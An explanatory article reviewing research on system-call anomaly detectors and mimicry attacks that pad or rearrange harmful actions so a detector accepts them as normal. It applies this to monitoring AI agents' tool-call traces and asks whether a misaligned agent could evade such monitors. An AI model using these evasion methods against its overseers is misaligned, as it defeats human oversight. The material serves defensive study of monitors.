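# Mimicry attacks on sequence-based anomaly detection, and what they mean for overseeing AI agents

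## What is a sequence-based anomaly detector, and what is a mimicry attack?

A sequence-based anomaly detector is a security tool that learns the usual order of a program's actions and raises an alarm when the order changes. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1990s to catch intruders on Unix machines. In a mimicry attack, the intruder evades the detector by doing harm through actions whose order still looks usual. Both ideas are now relevant to AI agents because researchers have begun to score agents' action histories with related detectors. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through outside services.

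*A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone et al., 2018) traces automated intrusion detection to two reports by James Anderson, from 1972 and 1980, and describes the two families of tools that followed. Misuse detectors compare activity with a list of known attacks, as antivirus software does. They raise few false alarms but generally miss new kinds of attack. Anomaly detectors learn a description of normal behaviour, called the baseline, and flag whatever departs from it far enough. They can catch attacks nobody has recorded before, but they raise more false alarms. If an attack is under way while the detector is learning, the baseline may also count that attack as normal.

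### From system calls to an alarm

A program can do little damage to a machine by computing alone. It has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network, and each such request is called a system call. Unix systems of the mid-1990s offered about 180 system calls. A program's trace is the ordered record of the calls it makes in one run. A call's arguments are the values the program passes with it, such as the path of the file to open.

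In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed building the baseline from traces. To keep it simple, they used only the order of the calls, ignoring arguments and timing. They monitored only programs that run with full administrative rights, since these can do the most harm and have a narrow range of behaviour. A complete trace of such a program hardly ever repeats, but short stretches of it do, because the calls sit at fixed places in the code.

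The method took its usual form over the next three years, under the name stide (for "sequence time-delay embedding"). It works like this:

1. Record traces of the program while it does ordinary work and, one hopes, nobody is attacking it.
2. Slide a window of six consecutive calls along each trace, one call at a time, and store every distinct window. The store is the baseline.
3. Slide the same window along a new trace. Every window that is missing from the store is a mismatch.
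4. Keep a running count of the mismatches among the last 20 windows, and raise an alarm when the count reaches a chosen threshold.

The 1996 version stored pairs of calls ("read, with mmap two places later") instead of whole windows, and it set no threshold because its designers only wanted to see the numbers. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) switched to whole windows. The running count and its threshold come from *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999), which compared several detectors.

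The first results were encouraging. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 specially written messages through sendmail, a large Unix mail program, and collected over 1.5 million calls, which reduced to about 1,500 stored pairs. Ordinary runs of other programs mismatched sendmail's baseline in roughly 5 to 32 per cent of comparisons. Successful attacks on sendmail itself mismatched in only 0.3 to 4.2 per cent, since most of an attack's trace is normal sendmail activity. But the odd calls cluster, so stide counts mismatches over a short stretch rather than the whole run.

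The team also named attacks they expected to miss. One was an intruder logging in under somebody else's account. Another was a race condition, in which the attacker grabs a file just before the program restricts access to it, while the program keeps making its normal calls. Neither attack leaves anything unusual in the trace.

Behaviour can also be unusual without being an attack. Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguished between normal behaviour and legal behaviour. A program that runs out of disk space will execute error code that its programmers wrote for that purpose, and the detector should still flag it because it is unusual. An alarm therefore shows only that the behaviour is unfamiliar, and somebody still has to find out whether it is harmful.

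How many alarms that person has to deal with depends on the threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent activity. The usual measure of false alarms is the false-positive rate, the share of benign traces that a detector flags. Warrender and colleagues counted individual decisions instead of traces, because a program that runs for days can set off the alarm many times. The two measures can give very different results. A typical trace in their data had roughly a thousand calls, so one wrong decision in a thousand amounts to about one false alarm per trace. At a threshold where stide detected 96.9 per cent of intrusions on average, its false-positive rate varied by orders of magnitude between programs.

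Until then, the detector only reported anomalies. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, built it into the core of the Linux operating system and made it respond to them. Their system, pH (for "process homeostasis"), went back to storing pairs. It monitors every running program and counts the anomalous calls, *m*, among the last 128. It then delays each further call in proportion to 2^*m*, so a single mismatch causes a delay too short to notice. With the setting they used in their tests, four recent anomalies delay every call by 0.64 seconds, and ten would delay it by about 41 seconds. Delays that long can trigger timeouts and effectively end the program.

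They tried pH on three attacks. The delays alone stopped one by stalling it for at least two hours. The other two, both against a remote-login server, slowed down but still succeeded until pH also blocked suspect processes from starting new programs. Daily use on the researchers' own computers went less smoothly. pH first disrupted harmless programs such as a desktop clock and a battery monitor, and delaying the program that controls the display could freeze a user's entire session.

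### What a baseline lets through

A toy example shows what the method can miss. Each letter stands for a system call, and a program has produced two benign traces, A B C and D B E. With windows of two calls, the store holds A B, B C, D B and B E.

A new trace, A E B, has the windows A E and E B. Neither is in the store, so there are two mismatches. The trace A B E has the windows A B, which is in the first benign trace, and B E, which is in the second. It therefore has no mismatches, even though neither benign trace contains A B E. With windows of three calls, the store would hold only A B C and D B E, so A B E would be a mismatch.

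A detector of this kind therefore accepts any trace that can be pieced together from overlapping stored windows, even if that trace was not among its benign ones. Some of this flexibility is useful, since a detector that accepted only exact repeats of old traces would raise an alarm on nearly every run. But the additional traces include what *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) calls "impossible paths", which are sequences of calls that the program's code could never produce.

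If the benign traces stay the same and the detector tolerates no mismatches, a longer window can shrink the surplus but never enlarge it. A trace whose seven-call windows are all in the store would also pass with six-call windows, because each six-call window sits inside a seven-call window that some benign trace contained. But a trace that passes with six-call windows can still fail with seven-call windows, as A B E shows on a smaller scale.

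The New Mexico group chose a window of six calls by trial, because with shorter windows one of their recorded intrusions produced no mismatches. In 2002 Tan and Maxion offered an explanation in *Why 6?* and tested the principle behind it on artificial data. They trained stide on a stream of a million elements, then planted sequences of two to nine elements in test streams. Each planted sequence was absent from the training data, but all of its shorter pieces were present (A B E is a sequence of this type). They ran the detector with every window length from 2 to 15. It caught a planted sequence when the window was at least as long as the sequence, and otherwise missed it completely. No threshold helps when the window is too short, because there are no mismatches to count. On this account, six worked because the shortest new sequence in the intrusion that shorter windows missed was six calls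 long. Another attack might contain only longer new sequences, which a window of six would miss.

The obvious remedy is a much longer window, but that requires more training data to avoid false alarms on benign behaviour. The sendmail baseline in the 1998 study contained 53 different calls, which could form about 22 billion different windows of six and about 1.7 × 10^17 windows of ten. A program uses only a small fraction of these, but the number it uses grows with window length, and any benign window missing from the training traces causes a false alarm when it appears later. Warrender and colleagues added training traces until fewer than one new window appeared per ten traces. By that rule, windows of ten needed a much larger training set than windows of six.

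Inoue and Somayaji measured how many false alarms a detector raises when its training set stays fixed. They used traces of named, a program that looks up internet addresses, with 21 days for training and 12 for testing, and counted every anomalous call in the test period as a false alarm. They also compared whole windows with the older pair method, which is more permissive. If the toy case gains a third benign trace, A C E, whole windows of three still catch A B E, but the pair method lets it through, because A has come just before B, B just before E, and A two places before E, though never all in one trace.

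| Window length | Distinct windows accepted, whole-window store | False alarms a day | Distinct windows accepted, pair store | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 958 | 9 | 9.4 million | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2,440 | 34 | 2.7 trillion | 0.9 |
| 32 | about 48,900 | 1,534 | about 10^44 | 7 |

A detector that matches whole windows of 32 calls raises more than one false alarm a minute for one program on one machine. Matching pairs of calls instead makes the false alarm rate tolerable at that window length, because the pair method accepts a vastly larger set of sequences. Inoue and Somayaji think this tradeoff is good overall, but say it may leave the pair method more open to mimicry.

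### Mimicry, and the case of AI agents

Accepting A B E is harmless if A B E does nothing bad, but some traces may be both acceptable to the detector and useful to an attacker. In a mimicry attack, someone arranges a harmful course of action so that the detector accepts its trace as normal. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) explains the name by comparison with the immune system, which inspired the original detection method. A good mimic passes for part of the body. If the detector ignores arguments, the attack's trace can even be identical to one it has already seen, since opening a mail message and opening the list of passwords are both recorded as "open a file".

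Mimicry differs from the misses that the 1996 team predicted because the attacker evades the detector on purpose. A race condition attack escapes detection because of the kind of attack it is, whether or not the attacker knows about the detector. A mimicry attacker is adaptive, which means they know something about the detector and adjust the attack to evade it. Somayaji and Forrest warned that an attacker could use pH's baseline files, which any user of the machine could read, to design an attack that was harder to detect. Wagner and Soto assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the method and a fair idea of the baseline, and they found a harmful sequence that produced no mismatches against a baseline they had trained with pH.

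An AI agent also leaves a trace, but it consists of tool calls instead of system calls. A tool call is a request to an outside service, made up of a tool name and arguments. For example, an assistant that has to move a meeting might search a calendar, read an e-mail and send a reply. With enough recorded runs, one can build a baseline of temporal statistics, which describe the order, frequency and timing of actions but not their content or effects. These statistics would be the same if the assistant attached the company's accounts to the reply and sent it to a stranger instead of a colleague.

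An AI agent can do harm because it has been hijacked or because it is misaligned. A hijacked agent has been redirected by an outsider, usually through instructions planted in text that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, without an outsider's involvement. In a request for information on the security of AI agents, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), the US standards agency NIST lists the risks of models that meet "adversarial data" separately from the risk that a model takes harmful actions without adversarial input, for instance because it pursues "misaligned objectives".

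A hijacked agent is close to the case the Unix researchers studied, in which an outsider takes over a program with a settled routine and has to learn about the detector to evade it. A misaligned agent, which produces the trace, is itself the adversary. The question is how much of the older evidence on mimicry applies to detectors for AI agents, and in particular whether a capable misaligned agent could do harm while the order, frequency and timing of its tool calls stayed within the baseline.

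## What did the mimicry studies of 2002 show, and what did they leave untested?

Early tests of anomaly detectors mostly used existing attacks, whose writers had no reason to take the detector into account. Wagner and Soto asked what would happen once attackers did. Attackers have a reason to study a detector that becomes popular, so good results against existing attacks may not last. Wagner and Soto developed a general test for whether a detector is vulnerable to mimicry. They tried it on pH, mainly because it was the only such system whose full source code they could get.

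### When is a mimicry attack possible?

They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, because the code of any widely used detector is likely to leak. They also assumed that the attacker can roughly predict the baseline, because copies of a program that run on the same operating system with the same settings behave much alike and so should have similar baselines. The attacker needs to know only part of the baseline, since a trace made entirely of windows from that part will pass.

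The remaining assumption is that the attacker can take control of the program without leaving anything unusual in the trace. Many attacks of the time used a buffer overflow, in which oversized input spills into neighbouring memory and causes the program to run the attacker's code. The overflow itself makes no system call, so a detector that monitors only system calls misses it. Wagner and Soto acknowledged that some takeovers do leave signs in the trace.

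Given such an attacker, let *A* be the set of all traces that the detector accepts, and *M* the set of all traces that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when at least one trace belongs to both sets:

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

This restates the definition, but it is useful because a computer can check it for detectors like stide. With windows of six, stide needs only the last five calls to check whether the next one completes a stored window. One can therefore draw the detector as a finite-state automaton, a limited set of states connected by arrows. Each state stands for the last five calls, and each stored window supplies one arrow, from its first five calls to its last five. Any other call leads to an alarm state that has no way out. *A* consists of every route that avoids the alarm state.

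*M* can take the same form, with states that record how many of the attack's necessary steps are complete. A standard method merges the two maps into one, and searching it shows whether any route completes the attack without raising an alarm. For the detector and attack that Wagner and Soto studied, the merged map had a few tens of thousands of states, and the search took less than a second.

The toy detector with the stored windows A B, B C, D B and B E illustrates the check (plain letters are system calls here, not sets). Suppose an attacker needs to make call A and later call E. The direct trace A E fails because it is not a stored window. But if an extra B in between doesn't interfere with the attack, A B E also achieves the goal, and the detector accepts it, so the two sets overlap. With windows of three, the only traces of three or more calls that pass are A B C and D B E. Neither has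 an A before an E, so the overlap disappears.

A detector that tolerates a few mismatches accepts more traces, which makes *A* larger. The check still works, because the map needs only a finite number of extra states to track recent mismatches. Wagner and Soto calculated that a rule counting mismatches over the last 20 windows multiplies the number of states by 60,460.

*M* is also larger than it looks from a single attack script. An attacker can pad an attack with calls that don't affect its success, and Wagner and Soto found that nearly all Linux system calls could serve as padding. The attacker can also often replace a call with another that does the same job, and can reorder some steps. If the detector ignores arguments, changing them gives the attacker more versions to choose from.

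An attacker can do some harm without changing the trace. Wagner and Soto imagined a hijacked mail program that reverses the meaning of a sentence in every third message from a company's chief executive. A detector that monitors system calls can't detect this, because the program still makes the same calls. They thought an attacker could do only limited damage to the rest of the machine this way, because a program needs a system call to reach anything outside itself.

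If the search finds a trace in the overlap, the detector will accept at least one harmful trace, but finding nothing rules out only the versions of the attack that somebody thought to include in *M*. The experiment on pH produced both outcomes in turn.

### The experiment on an FTP server

Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on wuftpd, a file-transfer server, using hundreds of large downloads. For the attack, they picked a publicly available script more or less at random. It exploited a known vulnerability in wuftpd, escaped the part of the file system the server was confined to, and opened a command shell with full administrative rights. pH detected the script in its original form.

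Wagner and Soto then built the two maps and searched for an overlap. They found none, even with padding allowed, because no accepted trace could include three of the kinds of call that the script used. Two of those calls served only to give the attacker an interactive shell, and the attack could do without the third, so they changed the attack by hand. Instead of opening a shell, the new version added a hidden administrator account to the machine's password file, which they judged to be about as harmful.

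This time the search found a trace with no mismatches. Eight of its calls carry out the attack, and well over a hundred others are padding that makes every window match one seen in training. Once the software was written, finding the trace took a few hours. Wagner and Soto then ran the trace through stide as a separate check and again got zero mismatches. Since stide is stricter than pH, pH should also accept the trace, whatever its alarm threshold.

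The detector did limit the attacker. An intruder with an interactive shell can look around and decide what to do next, but the revised attack could only carry out steps fixed in advance. The result is also more striking because the training was so narrow. If the server had handled uploads and mistyped commands during training, the detector would have stored more windows, and a mimic would have had more sequences it could use without raising an alarm.

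Wagner and Soto acknowledged that they never turned the trace into a working attack or ran it against a machine protected by pH. They tested one attack on one program, under one operating system in its default configuration, with one detector. They also wrote that their example would have been more convincing if it had worked without changes to the original attack. They considered the result "enough to establish the presence of a risk", but not enough to show how large the risk was.

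Wagner and Soto also left two of the assumptions untested. They read the baseline directly from the copy of pH they had trained, so the experiment does not show how well an outsider could predict the baseline of somebody else's machine. They did not estimate how many security holes would give an attacker enough control, and enough room for code, to carry out such a long trace. A newer version of pH, which used windows of nine calls instead of six, came out after they had finished the work, and they did not test it. It is unknown whether nine calls would have been enough to remove the overlap.

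### The detector's blind spot

A team at Carnegie Mellon University reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Tan and Maxion used the term "minimal foreign sequence" for a new sequence whose shorter pieces are all familiar. Stide misses any such sequence that is longer than its window.

They listed the minimal foreign sequences in eleven of the New Mexico group's traces of attacks on sendmail to find out where the standard window of six came from. Ten of the traces contained one that was only two calls long, so a window of two would have caught them. The eleventh contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long. If the New Mexico group had not recorded that attack, a window of two would have looked sufficient. Another research team had found that a window of two worked as well as six on its own data.

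Tan and Maxion cautioned that nobody had shown the foreign sequences in these traces came from the attacks. Something else might have happened on the machine during the recording, or there might have been too little training data. This caution also affects the detector's earlier successes, because the six-call sequence that the standard window length was based on could have been a false alarm.

Tan and Maxion also compared stide with a detector that estimates how likely each event is, given the events just before it. On their artificial data, this detector caught every planted sequence at every window length they tried, including the cases stide missed. The blind spot therefore comes from stide's exact matching and is not common to all sequence detectors. But the comparison favoured the second detector, because Tan and Maxion had built the planted sequences from pieces that were rare in the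 training data. A detector that uses probabilities can flag rare pieces, while stide treats a window that occurred once in training the same as one that occurred a million times. They did not test sequences built from common pieces, which a careful mimic would presumably prefer.

Tan and Maxion ended the paper by asking whether an attacker could use the blind spot deliberately, by changing an attack until its trace contained only familiar sequences, or only foreign sequences too long for the window. They said their preliminary results suggested this was possible.

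*Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (Tan, Killourhy and Maxion, 2002) appeared in October 2002, a month before Wagner and Soto's paper. It presented a method for finding a detector's weaknesses and altering common attacks to exploit them. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion applied the method to stide while the detector monitored two standard Unix programs, one that traces network routes and one that changes passwords. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, describe this work and a follow-up by the same group as the first implementations of mimicry attacks on stide. Wagner and Soto said that the research was independent of theirs and reached similar results by different methods. The agreement matters because Wagner and Soto's own evidence came from a single program and a trace that they had never run as an attack.

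Li and Das (2018), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, put the blind spot into a more general form. Write *w* for the window length, *f* for the length of the shortest foreign sequence in an attack's trace, and *b* for the length of the shortest foreign sequence in later benign traces. Leaving alarm thresholds aside, stide catches the attack if *w* ≥ *f* and raises no false alarms if *w* < *b*. A window length that does both exists only if

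*f* < *b*

Suppose that benign runs sometimes contain a new sequence of five calls (*b* = 5), and that the shortest foreign sequence in an attack has seven (*f* = 7). A window of seven catches the attack, but any window of five or more raises false alarms. A mimic therefore does not have to evade every window, because once *f* is at least as large as *b*, defenders can catch the attack only by accepting some false alarms.

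### Can an attacker hide the whole attack?

The most direct objection to the 2002 results is that they assume a silent takeover. Wagner and Soto made the start of their trace fit the five calls that the server had made just before the attacker gained control, but they did not count mismatches from before that point. Until the takeover succeeds, the attacker cannot choose the program's calls and can only send it strange input. The program may respond by running error-handling code that it seldom uses, and the detector may flag that. This part of an attack is hard to change, because that usually means finding another way to exploit the hole, or another hole.

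Measurements on real attacks support the objection. When stide and pH monitored published attacks on four Unix programs, one of them a later version of the same FTP server, the takeover phase caused mismatches in every attack. Even if the rest of each attack had caused no mismatches, stide would have flagged 3 to 25 per cent of the windows in the full trace. On the FTP server, 73 per cent of stide's mismatches came before the attacker had full control.

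A burst of mismatches at that stage could be enough for pH to stop an attack before it does harm. At the setting Somayaji and Forrest used in their tests, 20 recent anomalies would delay each further call by nearly twelve hours, even if the attacker's later steps were flawless.

Not every attack can be detected so early, however. Li and Das plotted where the foreign sequences fell in a set of recorded attacks. An attack on the printing program lpr contained foreign sequences from its first stage, but the first stage of a buffer overflow in named, the internet address program, contained none. An attacker who can choose between several vulnerabilities has a reason to pick one that can be exploited without producing foreign sequences. The objection also applies only to an adversary who has to break in.

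Li and Das also argued that the number of sequences an attacker must hide would discourage mimicry. They counted the distinct minimal foreign sequences in repeated runs of seven attacks. The counts ranged from 2 to 78, and two runs of a buffer overflow against a screen-locking program had 68 each. Since a single one of these sequences can produce a mismatch, they reasoned that the attacker must hide them all.

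That argument is weaker than the counts suggest, because the recordings are of attacks that nobody had tried to disguise. The counts measure how much an ordinary attack stands out, not how much work it takes to disguise one. Wagner and Soto rewrote the part of the attack that follows the takeover and had a program search for a version with no foreign sequences, rather than removing them one at a time. For that part, 68 foreign sequences need not be much harder to remove than two. The counts matter more for sequences from the takeover phase, which the attacker cannot freely rewrite, but Li and Das did not count the two phases separately.

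They also pointed out that the 2002 experiments covered only system calls, so in their view the results do not settle how a sequence detector would perform on a different and better chosen record of events. The overlap test applies to any record that a finite-state detector reads, but whether *A* and *M* overlap depends on which events are recorded, how much padding they allow, and how varied benign behaviour is.

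Inoue and Somayaji questioned how often attackers can use mimicry. Somayaji had helped design pH, so he was defending his own line of work, but readers can check the point against the attacks in the New Mexico group's 1996 paper. Most of those attacks injected no code and instead misused features or mistakes already in the program, for example by tricking sendmail into overwriting a file of the attacker's choice. The program's own code makes the calls in such an attack, so the attacker has little chance to rearrange or pad them. Inoue and Somayaji found only one attack in the set, a buffer overflow, that could reasonably have become a mimicry attack.

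They concluded that mimicry deserved no more attention than false alarms or the range of attacks that a detector can catch. They noted that attackers can also get around virus scanners and firewalls, which people still use because both stop many attacks at a tolerable cost. This is a fair argument about ordinary intruders, many of whom will never study the detector, but it is weaker for a determined one. The 1996 set is a small collection of attacks that the researchers had available, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for a vulnerability that allows mimicry.

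The trace that Wagner and Soto found could still be detected, because padding calls often carry odd arguments. Inoue and Somayaji report that a detector built a year later to check system-call arguments caught the attack.

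## How did defenders respond, and what did each response cost?

Defenders added several kinds of information to the order of calls, including the calls' arguments. In terms of the overlap test, each addition should shrink the set of traces that the detector accepts, ideally until none of them serves the attacker. But the detector still has to accept the program's benign behaviour, and something has to collect the extra information while the program runs. Each addition may therefore cause false alarms, slow the program, or require giving the detector deeper access to the machine.

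### Checking the arguments

In 2006 Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, described a detector that ignores the order of calls and judges each call by its arguments. For every program, it keeps a separate profile of each kind of call. Four models supply the profile, and the simplest learns how long a text argument, such as a file path, usually is. If the lengths seen in training have mean μ and variance σ², a longer string of length *l* gets the score

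*p*(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)²

A string's score is an upper limit on the probability of a length at least that far from the mean. The limit comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. If paths average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a path of 30 characters scores 0.25 and one of 300 characters scores about 0.0003. An attacker can make an odd sequence of calls look normal by padding it, but padding an overlong string lowers its score further.

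Another model measures how unevenly a string uses its characters, which helps expose machine code where text belongs. A third learns the string's usual structure. The last checks whether an argument always takes one of a few values. If a web server only ever switches to one limited user account, for example, a switch to the administrator's account is suspicious. A Bayesian network, which models how the scores depend on one another, then combines them into a probability that the call is anomalous. It gives less weight to a model whose training data varied a lot. When the threshold was set to catch every attack, this method raised half as many false alarms as adding up the scores.

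Mutz and colleagues tested the detector on recordings that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in 1999 to compare intrusion detectors. It caught all 25 buffer-overflow attacks on four programs and raised 39 false alarms. A detector that stored windows of calls, as stide does, missed three of the attacks and raised 208 false alarms. Three other methods that used only the calls missed two to twelve attacks and raised 116 to 179 false alarms. These totals exclude attacks that leave no sign in the system-call log. They also exclude cases where someone obtains secret information through normal use of a badly configured system, because the detector cannot detect them.

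The team also ran the FTP attack script that Wagner and Soto had used as their starting point. The detector flagged 86 calls, 84 of which had binary data in an argument. Many of these came from the script's repeated attempts to find settings that worked, but the attack cannot succeed without at least one such call. Because the detector checks each call separately, putting other calls around it does not affect whether it is flagged.

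That reasoning holds for padding, although Mutz and colleagues ran the script undisguised. They acknowledged that an attacker who also imitated normal arguments could still get through. A harmful tool call with ordinary-looking arguments could get through in the same way. They suggested running their detector alongside a sequence detector, so that an attacker would have to evade both. But if either detector can raise an alarm, the defender has to handle false alarms from both. Mutz and colleagues gave no figures for the combination.

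On the research group's own mail server, the detector trained for two days and then monitored three programs for five. It raised 15 false alarms in about 496,000 calls, or three a day. After only an hour of training on a simulated server, it raised 15 in five hours, some of them because a new user had logged in. Speed was less of a problem. A busy FTP server made about 210 monitored calls a second, and its users saw no slowdown. At roughly 3,000 calls a second, processor load rose from about 40 to 58 per cent. Somebody also has to choose suitable models for each kind of argument and estimate the probabilities in the network.

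### Reading the program's internal state

A detector can also check where in the program a call came from. In 2004 Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors that read part of a running program's memory each time the program makes a system call. These detectors can read the program counter, which gives the place in the code that issued the call, and the return addresses, which show the chain of functions that led there.

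The toy traces A B C and D B E show how this helps. With windows of two calls, A B E passed because the detector treated the B after A and the B before E as the same call. If the two calls come from different places in the code, the detector stores them as B₁ and B₂. In the benign traces, only B₁ follows A and only B₂ comes before E, so the detector now rejects A B E with either B. If both calls come from the same place but the program reached it through different functions, they have the same program counter and only the return addresses distinguish them.

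Gao and colleagues trained detectors on four web and file-transfer servers, using four to nine million calls for each server. They then searched for the shortest accepted trace that would add a hidden administrator account, the same goal as Wagner and Soto's revised attack. On one version of the Apache web server, a detector that recorded return addresses and used only the previous call as context accepted a 28-call trace that achieved this goal. With the previous two calls as context, it accepted no such trace, but a detector that recorded only the program counter still did.

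So no sequence that carried out that attack on that server would have passed the detector. But Gao and colleagues searched for only one fixed set of steps, and a different set that did similar damage might still have passed. Wagner and Soto's first search had the same limitation.

Attackers can imitate the added information too. Gao and colleagues forged return addresses without being detected, which earlier work had largely dismissed as a possibility. They attacked a small program they had written for the purpose, and defeated their own versions of two published detectors and an independent version of one of them. Forgery makes the attack larger, because it has to carry the false addresses. On one FTP server these addresses took up several kilobytes in some settings, and many security holes leave room for much less. To make forgery harder, Gao and colleagues suggested shuffling the program's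 addresses, but noted that code already running inside the program might be able to read the new ones.

Collecting return addresses increased a large computing job's running time by about 6 per cent, from 80.2 to 84.9 seconds, and the time spent inside the operating system by 27 per cent. The method also needs a modified operating system that reads the program's memory at every call. Gao and colleagues recommended recording return addresses, grouping calls that always occur together, and remembering the last two groups.

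They did not measure false alarms. They assumed that the training data contained all of the program's normal behaviour, in which case a more sensitive detector is better. Inoue and Somayaji's figures for longer windows suggest that this assumption is doubtful.

### Following the branches

Every system call sets off a long series of smaller steps. In *Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed using the sequence of branches as the trace. A branch is a point where execution moves to another place in the code, for instance because a test succeeded or failed. Recent processors can record this sequence in hardware, both in the program and in the operating system.

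Padding is easier to detect in a record of the branches taken during each call. Many of the calls that a mimic adds are meant to fail, and a detector that stores only call names can't tell a failed call from a successful one. Yi and colleagues compared a normal request to open a file with one that failed because it contained an invalid value. Their branches first differed at the 23rd. After the 27 branches listed, the normal request took another 364 and the failed one another 159, which handled the error. Benign calls sometimes fail too, so the branch record helps only when that kind of failure is rare in the training data.

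A single successful request to open a file therefore adds about 390 events to the trace. There are also far more possible branches than system calls, which makes a store of exact windows impractical. Yi and colleagues instead trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for long sequences, to predict each branch from those before it. They scored a trace of *l* branches by how badly the network predicted it on average:

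−(1/*l*) Σ log *P*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

If the network had given every branch that occurred a probability of 0.9, the score would be about 0.1, compared with 2.3 at a probability of 0.1. To keep the model manageable, the network distinguishes only the most common branch addresses and groups the rest as "unknown".

Yi and colleagues trained models for three server programs and tested them on publicly available attacks. Nearly all the traces that contained attacks scored high, but so did a few benign ones, apparently because they included rare events. For example, one program monitored other computers, and one of those computers had crashed. Hofmeyr and colleagues had pointed out this difference between unfamiliar and harmful behaviour twenty years earlier, and recording more detail does not remove it.

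These results were preliminary, and none of the attacks was a mimicry attack. Yi and colleagues planned to test working mimicry attacks later. They said that recording branches adds little overhead, but they gave no timings for it or for running the network over so many events. They believed that mimicry remains possible in theory, but that an attacker would struggle to find harmless branches to use as padding.

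### Counting hardware events

*Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2014) is one of the few papers in this literature to test padding against a finished detector. Instead of system calls, the detector uses counters built into the processor, which count events such as loading data from memory or wrongly predicting a branch. These counts are harder for an attacker to control than the choice of system calls, because they are side effects of everything the code does.

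The processor could count only four of these events at a time. Tang and colleagues read the counts after every 512,000 instructions and trained a model on clean runs of two common targets of attack, the Internet Explorer browser and Adobe's PDF reader. On the browser, the detector flagged every sample taken during an attack and 1.1 per cent of clean samples. Collecting the samples slowed programs by 1.5 per cent.

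A false-positive rate of 1.1 per cent would mean about five false flags a second on a busy machine. At a billion instructions a second, the detector would take about 1,950 samples a second, which the best version judged in groups of four. A defender would have to wait for several flags close together before acting, which may be workable because attacks typically lasted for nearly 20 samples.

For finer comparisons, Tang and colleagues used the area under the curve that plots detection against false positives, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guesswork. Their best result on the browser was 0.995, for the small piece of code that downloads the rest of the attack. The same set of counters scored 0.678 on the step before it, which took only about 2,200 instructions, less than half a per cent of a sample. The best result came from analysing the counts in a separate virtual machine.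 Running the analysis in the same virtual machine as the browser disturbed the counts and lowered the score to 0.918.

The researchers tested mimicry by assuming an attacker who knew exactly which four events the detector counted. The downloading code stood out because all four counts were unusually low, so they padded it with instructions that raised the counts without affecting the attack. The anomaly scores fell at first but rose again past a certain amount of padding, presumably because the counts had overshot the normal range. The four counts were also hard to adjust separately, since padding for one usually changed others.

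In the worst case, padding aimed at a single count reduced detection, measured by the area under the curve, by 6.5 per cent. An attacker might reduce it further, as Tang and colleagues expected would happen if padding for different counts were combined, which they did not try. They also did not test the kind of mimicry they considered most powerful, which mixes the attack with benign code from the program itself. They argued that the small space available to most attacks would make this very difficult.

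### Keeping part of the detector secret

Tang and colleagues suggested making the choice of events secret and changing it over time. If the detector picks four events from a pool of ten, and groups the samples in one of four ways, it has

C(10, 4) × 4 = 210 × 4 = 840

possible models, and a pool of twenty events gives 19,380. These numbers measure how hard it is to guess the current model. They say less about how hard it is to evade all of them, since an attack that kept all ten counts looking normal together would not need to guess. Tang and colleagues did not test the idea, but researchers at the same university had already tried secret randomisation on another kind of data.

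In 2006 Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, described a detector that reads the contents of network packets, the small units in which computers send data. Much as stide stores windows of calls, Anagram stores every distinct run of *n* bytes from its training traffic. A packet's score is the share of its runs that are new:

score = *N*(new) / *T*

where *T* is the number of runs in the packet. An attacker can lower the score by filling most of the packet with familiar text. To counter this, Anagram uses a secret pattern to split each packet into two parts, scores them separately and keeps the higher score. Suppose a packet has 1,000 runs, of which 50 are new, for a score of 5 per cent. If the split puts 45 of the new runs into one half, that half scores 9 per cent. Apart from runs that the split cuts through, the higher score can never be lower than the score for the whole packet, because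 the latter is a weighted average of the two. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can't tell where the padding will help.

The same arithmetic raises the scores of benign packets. Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of a university department's web traffic, tested it on the next 72 hours, and set the threshold to catch every attack in their collection. On average, the false-positive rate was about the same with a secret split as without one, but it varied more from one secret pattern to another. Very uneven splits performed badly. With an earlier detector, they had tried training a separate model for each part of the packet, which also stopped mimicry but required much more computation.

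The Anagram paper also considers an attacker who spreads an attack so thinly that each packet contains almost nothing new. To catch that, Anagram would have to flag nearly any unfamiliar content, and the paper estimates a false-positive rate of 10 to 25 per cent of all packets. It argues that this could still be useful if the flagged traffic went to a slower, closely monitored server instead of setting off an alarm. By the paper's formula, if that server takes 20 per cent longer than a normal one, the average response time rises by 2 to 5 per cent. One of the monitoring systems it discusses makes a program take three times as long, which would raise the average by 20 to 50 per cent.

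Also in 2006, Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi applied the same principle to system calls in *Syscalls Obfuscation for Preventing Mimicry and Impossible Paths Execution Attacks*. They added a module that follows each of a program's calls with a random number of extra calls that do nothing. The sequence detector learns the trace with the extra calls included. When the program runs again, the module checks that each call comes from the program's original code and, if so, repeats the same extra calls. An attacker who knows only the program's ordinary behaviour would therefore imitate the wrong trace. The module slowed a web server by only 0.07 per cent in a test on a small site, but it has to run inside the operating system, and the extra calls have to stay secret.

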